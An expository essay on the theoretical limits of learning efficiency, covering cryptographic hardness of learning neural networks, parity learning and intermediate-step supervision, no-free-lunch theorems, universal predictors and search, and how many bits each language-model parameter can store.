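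Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of hidden layers to two in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, assuming that learning with rounding is hard. In that problem, a secret list of whole numbers replaces the hidden bits. Each example contains a random list and a label. The label is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding the products, taking the remainder after division by a fixed number, and rounding the result. The rounding makes elimination fail, much as wrong labels do for parities.

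*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a single hidden layer is enough to make a network hard to learn if the labels contain a little random noise. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, another relative of noisy parity, is hard. Under that assumption, no efficient method can learn a rule whose output rises and falls like a wave along one unknown direction. A layer of ReLUs can imitate this wave with many short straight pieces, so no efficient method can learn all such networks.

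In each of these proofs, "hard" means that the computation needed grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Because the proofs use networks with specially chosen parameters, they rule out an efficient method for learning every network of a given depth, but a typical network might still be easy to learn.

### What the discoveries of autumn 2026 changed

All of these cryptographic results would fail if P equalled NP. A computer could then quickly find a small circuit that fits the examples, and a small circuit that fits enough examples also predicts new ones. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, and according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), none of OpenAI's October results brings a proof closer.

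The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture doesn't affect any of the results either. It shows that certain approximations are NP-hard, as Aaronson explains, but NP-hardness concerns the worst instances of a problem, whereas cryptography needs problems that are hard on randomly chosen instances. The theorem is more closely related to finding the parameters that fit a dataset best. But Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades earlier that fitting even a three-unit network exactly is NP-hard, and developers train networks successfully without finding the best fit.

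OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October matters more. ETH held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some positive constant. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The new algorithm needs about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed within a month.

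Researchers had used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to argue that the time needed to find k mutually connected points in a network of n points grows as n to a power proportional to k. The time needed to find a k-bit parity among n bits seems to grow in the same way. Any bound on learning that relied on ETH now has a false premise.

Daniely and Vardi's assumption survives in a weaker form. Each output bit of a local generator depends on only a few bits of its seed, so finding the seed is a problem of the same type as 3-SAT, and the new algorithm solves it in slightly less than exponential time. That is still far more than any fixed power of n, which is enough for their proof. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it changes nothing at realistic sizes.

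Problems such as learning with errors and learning with rounding are considered hard because of their connection to lattices, the regular grids of points behind the newest ciphers. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explains that some lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes ciphers faster, and that the most practical attacks had ignored this structure. Anthropic's algorithm uses it to solve some structured problems on a quantum computer in about n^(log n) steps, only a little more than a fixed power of n.

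In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimates that attacking even the weakest current standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The panel also reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for their security. The hardness proofs for networks with one and two hidden layers use unstructured lattices, so the assumption behind those proofs is now slightly better supported. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* mentions that an OpenAI model also proved that the closest vector problem, another lattice problem, is hard even to approximate within a polynomial factor, again in the worst case.

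Kearns and Valiant's result may be in more doubt. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected systems, but said that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the new post-quantum standards. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds the government's public wording too vague to settle which systems are weaker. If RSA is among them, the 1989 proof may lose its premise. The proof never applied to learners with a large quantum computer, which could break RSA anyway.

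| Rules that are hard to learn | Unproved assumption | Effect of the autumn 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Small formulas and shallow threshold networks | Breaking RSA is hard | In doubt until the companies publish details |
| ReLU networks with three hidden layers | Local pseudorandom generators exist | Slightly faster attack in theory, but the proof still holds under its assumption |
| ReLU networks with two hidden layers | Learning with rounding is hard | No new attack known |
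| ReLU networks with one hidden layer and noisy labels | Continuous learning with errors is hard | No new attack known |

One of the autumn's results is a lower bound that needs no unproven assumption. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proofs that VP and VNP differ, which show that computing the permanent, a certain sum of products of the entries in an n × n grid, takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of n. Nobody has turned this limit on calculating a known formula into a limit on learning an unknown one.

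### Learners that work with averages

Other limits on learning require no unproved assumption, but they apply only to learners that use data in a restricted way. In the statistical-query model, which Kearns introduced in 1993, a learner can query averages, such as how often the label is 1 when bit 7 is 1, but cannot see individual examples. Each answer may be wrong by up to some small amount τ.

Parities are very hard for such a learner because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. So a query can reveal a correlation larger than τ for at most 1/τ² candidates. For every other candidate, the answer could be the same as if the labels were random. With answers accurate to 0.001, each query therefore rules out at most a million candidates. The learner may need 17 million queries to find ten bits among 100, and 10⁷⁹ queries to find 50 bits among 1,000.

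Gaussian elimination is not subject to this bound because it uses the exact labels of individual examples. For parities without noise, the bound therefore limits a style of learning, and a learner that uses another style can learn them easily.

Gradient descent, as developers normally use it, works in the restricted style. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss over a batch of examples. If the loss is the squared error, the labels enter this calculation only through an average of the label multiplied by a function of the input. Theorists call a request for such an average a correlational query. A batch of a million examples gives the average to within about 0.001, and each step makes one query per parameter. A trillion-parameter model trained for a trillion steps would make 10²⁴ queries, far fewer than 10⁷⁹.

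The restriction has an exception. In 2020 Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that gradient descent on one example at a time, with enough numerical precision, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including elimination. But their network is an artificial construction whose starting parameters make it work like a general-purpose computer. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that any gradient-based method needs many steps to learn a parity when precision is limited and the data contain only final labels.

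Chen and colleagues prove a statistical-query bound for learning networks with two hidden layers, alongside their cryptographic result. For networks with a single hidden layer and no noise, earlier researchers had proved bounds only for correlational queries. Those bounds cover ordinary gradient descent on squared error but leave open whether another method could learn such networks quickly.

### How networks learn parities

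Networks can learn sparse parities at about the speed the theory allows. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained a variety of networks on these problems. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped. On small problems, the number of steps before the jump grew roughly as n^O(k), where n is the number of bits and k the number that matter. This is close to the statistical-query bound, although the training did not explicitly favor rules that use few bits.

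Barak and colleagues showed that the network makes steady progress during the long flat stretch, rather than trying random solutions until it hits the right one, as the loss curve might suggest. From the start, the average gradient pushes the weights on relevant bits slightly differently from the rest. The difference is at first too small to affect the network's predictions, but it accumulates over many steps until the relevant bits dominate. A plateau in a training run therefore may not mean that the method has reached its limit.

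Many rules are easier to learn than parities because part of the rule is useful by itself. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with a quantity called the leap. If each bit is coded as +1 or −1, a parity is the product of its bits, and the rule can be written as a sum of such products. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product adds when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible.

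For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because a network can first detect x₁, then use it to detect x₂, and then x₃. The single product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, because none of its bits helps without the other two.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that gradient training on d random inputs takes time proportional to d^max(leap, 2), apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs and ignoring constants, a ten-bit parity would take 10²⁰ steps, while a rule that builds up to the same parity one bit at a time would take 10⁴. They proved a version of the conjecture for certain rules and two-layer networks, under technical assumptions about the training procedure. The times match the lower bounds for correlational queries. They also showed that training finds the relevant inputs in sequence, and that the network stays near one partial solution for a while before moving to the next.

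If the conjecture holds more widely, the amount of computation needed to learn a skill depends less on how complicated the finished skill is than on the largest step the learner has to take without feedback. A better optimizer of the same kind couldn't avoid that step, so the remaining way to save computation would be to change the data.

### Showing the working

A learner can break a large leap into small ones if the training data include intermediate results. In the ten-bit parity problem, each example could also show the parity of two of the hidden bits, then that result combined with a third bit, and so on until the ninth result, which is the final label. For the first result, the learner has to choose among the 4,950 pairs that 100 bits can form. Each result then adds one more value to choose from, so there are 5,778 possible pairs for the ninth. Altogether the learner tests about 48,000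 pairs instead of 1.7 × 10¹³ sets, a reduction of more than eight orders of magnitude.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that a sequence model can learn a broad family of tasks when its training text includes intermediate results, even if it couldn't learn them from final answers alone. Each task must split into simple sub-tasks whose number grows no faster than a fixed power of the task's size, and each sub-task may depend on only a few earlier results. Theorists had previously shown that some learning is impossible without intermediate results, but had not shown that adding them makes it possible.

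Kim and Suzuki extended the analysis to a one-layer transformer. If training rewards correct intermediate parities as well as the final one, the model learns the parity in a single parameter update. This result relies on teacher forcing, in which the model always receives the correct earlier steps while it learns the next one. When the model must instead continue from its own earlier answers, it can still learn efficiently if additional data lets it check its steps for errors.

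These theorems help explain why worked solutions are such useful training data. A textbook that shows every step of a derivation can turn a rule that gradient descent couldn't find into a series of rules it can learn easily. But whoever writes the steps has to know them first. For a hidden parity, supplying even the first intermediate result requires knowing two of the bits the parity depends on. Rewarding a model for correct final answers doesn't replace this knowledge, because a chain of steps that uses one wrong bit gives the right answer half the time, the same as guessing.

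Ciphers are hard to learn partly because their users keep the intermediate results secret. When those results leak, for instance through small changes in a chip's power consumption, attackers can recover keys that they could not have worked out from inputs and outputs.

### Natural data are not ciphers

These results may not apply to nature or language, which nobody designed to be unlearnable. Partial knowledge usually improves predictions on ordinary data, unlike on a parity. A spam filter that checks only for the word "lottery" does better than chance, and a model that has learned only which words are common predicts text better than one that has learned nothing. People learned language and most crafts with limited brains, so the regularities that matter for those skills can't all take too long to find.

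Protein folding shows how little a hardness result may mean in practice. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard in simple models of proteins, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many real proteins accurately. The proofs covered arbitrary chains, without the clues available for real proteins. Evolution favours proteins that fold reliably, and the differences between related species' versions of a protein give clues to its shape.

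The objection is convincing for language and for most skills that people learn from one another, but it doesn't cover everything people want from AI. Codebreaking is an exception, because a good cipher leaves no partial clues for a learner to follow. Some scientific questions may be similar. Suppose a disease depends on a particular combination of five genes, and no smaller group of them shows any connection with it. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which form around 2.7 × 10¹⁹ groups of five. Medical records from a few thousand patients could contain enough information to identify the right group, but checking every group would take far too long. Nobody knows how common such relationships are, partly because they are hard to find.

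A scientist can sometimes avoid the search by running experiments. A learner that can choose its inputs can easily find a parity of 50 bits among 1,000 by flipping one bit at a time and checking whether the label changes. This takes 1,001 trials, or tens of thousands if noisy labels force it to repeat each trial. Similarly, a biologist who can switch off single genes in a cell that has the harmful combination may find all five quickly. Choosing the inputs doesn't help against a well-designed cipher, because cryptographers define security so that it holds even when the attacker can choose them.

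An AI system can also get past a hardness result by finding a flaw in its assumptions. A proof that learning a rule is as hard as breaking a cipher doesn't show that the rule is hard to learn if a model can work out how to break the cipher. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported had always been in the ciphers' underlying mathematics.

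## Does the no-free-lunch theorem set a ceiling?

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learning methods perform equally well when their results are averaged over all possible tasks. Almost all of those tasks have no pattern to learn, but real tasks often do, so some methods can still be more efficient than others on real tasks. The theorem also shows that a ceiling on efficiency exists only for a stated range of tasks and with some limit on what the learner may know beforehand.

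### Eight kinds of mushroom

Suppose mushrooms differ in three ways: the cap is red or brown, the cap has spots or doesn't, and the stem has a ring or doesn't. That makes eight kinds, each either edible or poisonous. A forager knows whether each of five kinds is edible and has to guess about the other three.

There are eight ways to label the three remaining kinds, and all of them are consistent with the five known labels. Any method the forager uses produces one set of guesses for these three kinds. Those guesses contain no mistakes in one of the eight cases, one mistake in three cases, two mistakes in three cases, and three mistakes in one case. If all eight cases are equally likely, the average number of mistakes is (0 + 3 + 6 + 3)/8, or 1.5 out of 3. A forager who always guesses the opposite has the same average.

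Wolpert (1996) proved this in general in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. All learning methods have the same expected error on inputs that weren't in the training data, when that error is averaged with equal weight over every possible way of labelling the inputs. With two labels, the error is 50% because, as with the mushrooms, exactly half of the labellings that fit the training data give any unseen input the label "edible".

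The result also applies to ways of choosing between learning methods. Cross-validation, a standard way, tests each method on examples held back from training and chooses the one with the best result. Wolpert showed that choosing the one with the worst result works just as well on average. This does not contradict the bounds on sample complexity, which count errors on all inputs, including any that the learner has already seen.

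In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a version of the theorem for methods that search for the highest point of an unknown function by evaluating one point after another. Averaged over all functions, any two methods that never revisit a point do equally well, so walking downhill finds the summit as quickly, on average, as walking uphill. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a set of equally likely functions, this result holds if and only if the set contains every rearrangement of each function's values. Very few sets meet this condition. With ten points and two possible heights, only 2,048 of about 10³⁰⁸ sets do. The set of realistic landscapes doesn't meet it, because shuffling the altitudes on a map doesn't produce another plausible landscape.

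The forager can do better if a single feature decides which mushrooms are edible. Only six rules are then possible, since any of the three features could be the sign of an edible mushroom or of a poisonous one. Any two of these rules agree on at most four of the eight kinds, so the same five known kinds always settle which rule is true and allow a score of 100% on the other three. The highest possible score is therefore 50% for one distribution of tasks and 100% for another, and it is undefined unless a distribution is specified.

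### A world that favours simple patterns

Averaging over all labellings amounts to assuming that the past is no guide to the future, so it isn't surprising that all learners perform equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, quote an early criticism that this assumption defines a random universe "in which learning is impossible".

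*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes the criticism precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the data. There are too few short programs for most data to have one much shorter than the data itself. The chance that a random string of bits has a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string is less than one in 10²⁹. A uniform average over all possible data is therefore almost entirely an average over data without a pattern.

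On randomly labelled data, no model of limited size can do much better than guessing. Goldblum and colleagues prove a bound on how much better it can do. For a classifier that takes a million bits to describe and 100 million random yes-or-no labels, the loss can be at most about 0.007 below 0.693, the loss from giving each answer a probability of one half. But when they used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, from photographs to tables, the labels of most datasets shrank to well below their original size.

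Neural networks seem to favour simple patterns too, even on kinds of data they weren't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into a small picture with one pixel per column, then trained image-recognition networks on the pictures. The networks predicted the labels well, even though they are designed to detect local shapes and the pictures contained none.

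They also tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, but untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters also produced simple repeating sequences far more often than chance would.

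So one method can work on many different tasks, even though the theorem might seem to forbid it. But the evidence doesn't show that networks favour simplicity in the full sense of Kolmogorov's definition, because the formulas use only three arithmetic operations and the sequences from the untrained models were only ten symbols long. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) also objects that any decent predictor exploits visible regularities, so good compression is too weak a test of a preference for short programs.

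A pattern can be hard to learn even if a short program generates it, as the output of a secure cipher shows. Because simple patterns are more common in the world, the no-free-lunch theorem is not an obstacle to learning, but the computational obstacles remain.

### Good relative to what?

Wolpert answered the complaint about uniform averages by arguing that anyone who thinks the real distribution favours their method should prove it, and that as many distributions favour one method as another. His answer is close to David Hume's argument of the 1730s that past experience can't justify expectations about the future without assuming that the future will resemble the past.

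Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, who gives no reason to weight all labellings equally. A weaker theorem still holds without equal weighting. For every method that turns data directly into conclusions, there is a situation where it fails and another method succeeds. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that suit some situations and not others.

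They then point out that many standard methods use both data and a model supplied by the user, meaning a family of candidate rules. The method picks the rule in the family that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. If the family is not too flexible, learning theory guarantees that with enough data this rule will be nearly as good as the best in the family. Picking the rule with the most mistakes has no such guarantee. So one method can be better justified than another relative to a model, even though nobody can justify the model by mathematics alone.

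This doesn't refute Hume, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept, because the choice of family rests on further assumptions that also need justification. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise finds no absolute justification for any family. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account also fits a scientist who picks a model for a known problem better than a developer who trains one transformer on all kinds of data. Still, it suggests that a ceiling should be stated relative to a family of rules. Proofs about sample complexity already do this, since each gives the minimum number of examples that any method needs for a stated family.

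### When the answer is built in

A learner that starts with a narrower family of possible rules has less to learn. A forager who knows that a single feature determines the answer needs a few examples, and one who knows that the feature is the ring needs only one, to learn whether the ring is a good or bad sign. A forager with a complete guidebook needs none. In the weaker theorem, the method that succeeds where a given method fails can be a program that ignores its data and always outputs the correct rule.

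The usual definition of a learning algorithm includes programs that already contain a trained model's parameters. Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, gives the example of a program containing GPT-3's trained parameters. Similarly, a program containing Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters could "train" Chinchilla by copying them out, without learning anything. That takes about 7 × 10¹⁰ operations instead of 6 × 10²³, an efficiency gain of almost 13 orders of magnitude.

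A ceiling, then, is meaningful only if the designer can't store the answers in the program. One way to prevent this is to use tasks that didn't exist when the designer finished the program, such as predicting next year's news. Another is to count the size of the program itself. When Goldblum and colleagues measure compression, they add the size of the network and its code to the size of the compressed labels. The Hutter Prize, which rewards compressing a file of Wikipedia text, also counts the size of the decompression program, so contestants gain nothing by hiding the text inside it. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) traces its approach to this prize and the idea behind it, that compressing well and being intelligent are the same ability.

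A limit on program length would rule out plain copying. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the code for a training run might fill a few megabytes. But a few megabytes could hold knowledge that took a lot of computation to find, such as a network design that suits language unusually well. Whether that computation counts depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know what the next training run will cost can ignore it, just as they can ignore the teacher's training in distillation. Someone asking how little computation it could take for intelligence to arise from nothing has to include it, which in a comparison with people means asking what evolution built into the brain.

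To define an efficiency ceiling, we therefore have to specify a distribution of tasks, a required level of performance, the resources available and a limit on what the program may contain at the start. Without a specified distribution, we can only average over all possible tasks, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows that every method then performs equally well. The limit on the program's contents is needed because a program could otherwise start with the solutions already stored, and its efficiency would be limited only by the resources needed to copy them.

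### Solomonoff's universal predictor

A learner could consider every rule that a computer can follow, instead of choosing a family of rules. Ray Solomonoff worked out a predictor that does this in the 1960s. It takes a weighted average of the predictions of all programs, where a program of K bits starts with a weight of about 2^(−K), so shorter programs count more at first. Programs that predict badly then lose weight as the data arrive.

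The guarantee is easy to derive. Let μ(x) be the probability that the true source gives to a sequence x, and w the starting weight of that source. The average ξ(x) includes the term wμ(x) and no negative terms, so ξ(x) ≥ wμ(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w)

The left side is the predictor's total surprise in bits, and the first term on the right is the total surprise of someone who knows the true source. Not knowing the source therefore adds at most log₂(1/w) bits in total, which is about K bits, however long the sequence is.

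By this standard, current training is very wasteful with data. Suppose a one-gigabyte program could generate text like Chinchilla's training set, though nobody knows the real length. Over the entire text, Solomonoff's predictor would then incur at most about a gigabyte of extra loss from not knowing the program in advance. Chinchilla's final loss was about 0.25 per token above the fitted floor, which adds up to about 60 gigabytes over 1.4 trillion tokens, not counting the higher losses early in training.

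But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. It would have to determine which of infinitely many programs will ever produce more output, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in general. The starting weights also depend on the programming language. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that changing the language matters only up to a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator added. The constant can be large, though, and a designer could also build in the answer to a favourite problem by inventing a language in which that answer is one bit long.

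Approximations lose much of the guarantee. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study predictors whose expected total surprise is within η bits of the ideal average's. Suppose a source has a weight of 2^(−30) and η is 0.001. The ideal predictor's total squared error on that source is at most about 20. For the approximate predictor, the bound is about a million, and Li and Teng prove that errors of this order occur for some sources. But the approximation adds less than 0.001 when averaged over all sources by weight. A learner could therefore be near the ceiling on average and far below it on an unusual task. Li and Teng suggest that this may help explain why language models do well on benchmarks and badly on some rare tasks.

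Every predictor that a computer can run also fails completely on some simple sequence. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* gives a short proof, which builds the sequence by running the predictor and making each symbol the opposite of its guess. If the predictor guesses 0 first and then predicts that each symbol will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and every guess is wrong. The program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor's length therefore limits how general it can be. To learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate, it must itself be about n bits long, even with unlimited data and computing time.

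### Searching through all programs

Leonid Levin applied the same idea to computing time in 1973. Levin search works on problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each l-bit program a 2^(−l) share of the time, and stops when one of them outputs a correct answer. If the best program is l bits long and needs t steps, including the check, Levin search needs at most about 2^l × t steps.

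The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the number, so Levin search is as fast, up to a constant factor, as any method anyone will ever discover. In practice it is hopeless, because the constant can be enormous. If the best program is 100 bits long, about the length of a dozen typed characters, and takes one second, Levin search is guaranteed only to finish within 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or around three trillion times the age of the universe.

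Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced this factor to five. Hutter's algorithm divides its time among three processes. One goes through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within some time limit. Another calculates these limits for the case at hand. The third, which gets 80% of the time, runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit. The total time is at most

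5·t(x) + d·T(x) + c

where t(x) is the proven time limit of any chosen program on input x, T(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit, and d and c don't depend on x.

The extra running time is now in the constants. The constant c grows as 2 to the length of the proof in bits, so if the proof takes up one kilobyte, c is more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ steps. Hutter's example was matrix multiplication. For large enough matrices, his 2002 algorithm is within a factor of five of any provably correct method with an easily calculated time limit, including methods nobody had discovered. But the matrices would have to be far larger than any that could exist, so the algorithm had no practical use.

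Learning has universal methods of the same kind. Goldreich and Ron (1997), in *A Universal Learning Algorithm*, used Levin's idea to build a PAC learner whose running time is within a constant factor of the best possible for every family of rules. In the published paper they also claimed that the learner uses the fewest possible examples, but they withdrew that claim in 2008 after David Soloveichik showed that no learner can achieve both.

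Nakkiran's version runs the first log n programs on 99% of n examples, tests the results on the other 1%, and keeps the best. If any learning algorithm with the same time limit has an error that falls as n^(−α), with α below one half, this learner's error eventually falls at least as fast. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, in which the bad task is chosen after the number of examples is fixed. Nakkiran instead fixes the task and lets the number of examples grow. But the guarantee is impractical, because even a 20-bit algorithm is about the millionth program on the list, and the learner needs at least 10^300,000 examples to reach it.

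No learning algorithm can therefore improve on the exponents of this construction. All the progress developers care about is in how soon the good behaviour starts and how large the constants are, and the universal methods set no useful limit on either.

### Problems with no best algorithm

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no best possible method, although the idea of a ceiling assumes that one exists. His speed-up theorem shows that for any chosen speed-up, such as from t steps to log t, a mathematician can construct a problem where every program can be improved by that much. The improved program can be improved again in the same way, without end.

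Each improvement applies to all but finitely many inputs. The exceptions can include every input that anyone will ever use, and the faster programs are also longer because they store more facts about the problem in advance. The series of improvements ends once the input size and program length are fixed, because there are only finitely many programs up to a given length, and one of those that solve the problem takes the fewest steps. A training run has a fixed amount of data and code of a fixed length, so a minimum number of steps exists for it. Blum's theorem rules out a single formula that gives this minimum at every scale for every problem.

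The known examples are also artificial, since mathematicians built them to have this property. Hutter's algorithm avoids the theorem by considering only programs proven to be correct and to run within a time limit. This restriction is mild for most problems that people can state exactly, but more serious for learning, because nobody can prove that a language model predicts text correctly.

Hilary Putnam found a similar limit on what learners can learn, rather than how fast they learn it. Belot (2020) quotes his argument in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*. For any learning machine, there is a pattern it can never learn, such as a sequence in which every term differs from the machine's prediction. An engineer can build a second machine that learns this pattern and everything the first machine learns. But there is also a pattern the second machine can never learn, so "there cannot exist a cleverest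 learning machine". Belot proves similar results for several definitions of success, and for some of them shows that every method has an "evil twin", which succeeds only where the original fails.

Putnam's series of increasingly capable machines doesn't mean that useful learning can improve forever. Each new machine can learn a pattern chosen so that the previous machine fails on it, and such patterns may never occur in anything people want to predict. If the ceiling is an average over a fixed distribution of tasks, learning these patterns raises it only in proportion to their share of that distribution.

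## How much can each parameter store?

A language model stores what it learns in its parameters. In experiments, models stored about two bits per parameter when learning facts and three to four when learning random text. This capacity sets a minimum size for any model that must answer factual questions from memory, but it constrains skills and training compute much less.

### Counting the settings

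A model with N parameters of b bits each can't store more than Nb bits. The parameters have 2^(Nb) possible settings, and K random bits have 2^K possible values. If K is larger than Nb, at least two of these values lead to the same settings, and the trained model can't reproduce both. A billion parameters at 16 bits each can hold at most 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes. The data must be random because a designer could write a known dataset into the program itself.

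Most networks hold far less than this, because they have to turn their parameters into answers in a fixed way. The simplest case is the perceptron, which answers yes if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Suppose it has N weights and must learn random yes-or-no labels for P random patterns. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that the number of labellings it can reproduce is

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

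where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. When P is 2N, this is exactly half of the 2^P possible labellings. The change around that point is sharp. With 1,000 weights, a perceptron can learn a random labelling of 1,900 patterns 99% of the time, but of 2,100 patterns only about 1.5% of the time. Its capacity is therefore two patterns, or two bits, per weight. Elizabeth Gardner derived the same figure in 1988 with methods from statistical physics, which also work for other kinds of weight.

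The weights here can be real numbers with endless digits, so the counting bound is infinite, but the capacity is still two bits per weight. Extra digits don't raise it because a weighted sum can only divide the patterns in certain ways. If each weight must be +1 or −1, the counting bound is one bit per weight, and Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated in 1989 that a perceptron reaches about 0.83 bits.

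### Two bits of biography

No such calculation exists for a language model, so researchers measure its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so recording one person's facts takes 47.6 bits, plus a few for the name. A program then wrote a biography of each person, choosing among 50 wordings for each fact so that models couldn't rely on fixed sentences.

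Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of one million to 500 million parameters on these texts and added up the loss on the tokens that stated facts. A model that assigns a probability of 1 to every correct value has stored all 47.6 bits about a person, and one that guesses at random has stored none. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the fullest models held about two bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. Changing the depth or width made no difference, and neither did removing the layers where many researchers think models store facts. After some extra training on question-answering, the models could also answer questions about most of the people, so they hadn't just memorized sentences.

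With only 100 exposures, the figure fell to about one bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were irrelevant text about people who each appeared too rarely to be learned, the models stored 20 times less about the people in the useful eighth. Starting each useful text with a marker reduced the loss to a factor of two. Web text contains a lot of irrelevant detail and no reliable markers, so commercial models probably store well under two bits of useful facts per parameter.

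At two bits each, a trillion parameters would hold 2 × 10¹² bits, or 250 gigabytes, enough for 42 billion of these biographies. That is about five times the number of people alive. This estimate assumes the result holds for a model 2,000 times larger than any in the experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a seven-billion-parameter model could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

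### Three and a half bits of noise

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string carries 704 bits. Since the strings have no pattern, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The amount memorized grew with the dataset and then levelled off at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter. For one model with 6.9 million parameters, it levelled off at 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings.

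These models stored their parameters at 16 bits. Going to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.8 bits per parameter, so nearly all the extra bits went unused.

Morris and colleagues' figure is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's partly because the two experiments count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts in their biographies, although the parameters also have to store the surrounding English and connect each name to its facts in any wording. Morris and colleagues count everything in their random strings, and the model only has to continue a string it has seen in exactly the same form. They also trained for much longer. Their 6.9-million-parameter model would have seen each of 36,000 strings about 57,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that more than 1,000 exposures would have helped much, but nobody seems to have separated the two explanations.

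The measured capacity also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test of Morris and colleagues with random labels instead of random strings and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. All these values come from gradient training, which may not use the parameters as fully as possible, so they are lower bounds on what the parameters could hold. The only proven upper bound is still the number of bits in the file.

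Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text, which has patterns to learn. The models memorized small datasets almost completely. As the information in a dataset approached a model's capacity, the model's loss on new text rose. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, the model memorized less about each text and its loss on new text fell quickly. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store every text separately has to save space by storing what the texts have in common.

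Today's models are far past this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can hold 29 billion bits. If its developers train it on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with one of its Llama models, it can store only one bit for every 520 tokens. Most of its success at prediction therefore has to come from regularities that apply to many texts.

### How few bits will do?

If a parameter holds two to four bits of information, storing it at 16 bits looks wasteful. Developers often quantize a finished model, which means rounding each parameter to one of a small number of values. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to eight bits did not reduce the amount of factual knowledge stored, but rounding to four bits reduced it from two bits per parameter to 0.7. The counting bound allows four bits per parameter at that precision, so the loss came from the rounding method.

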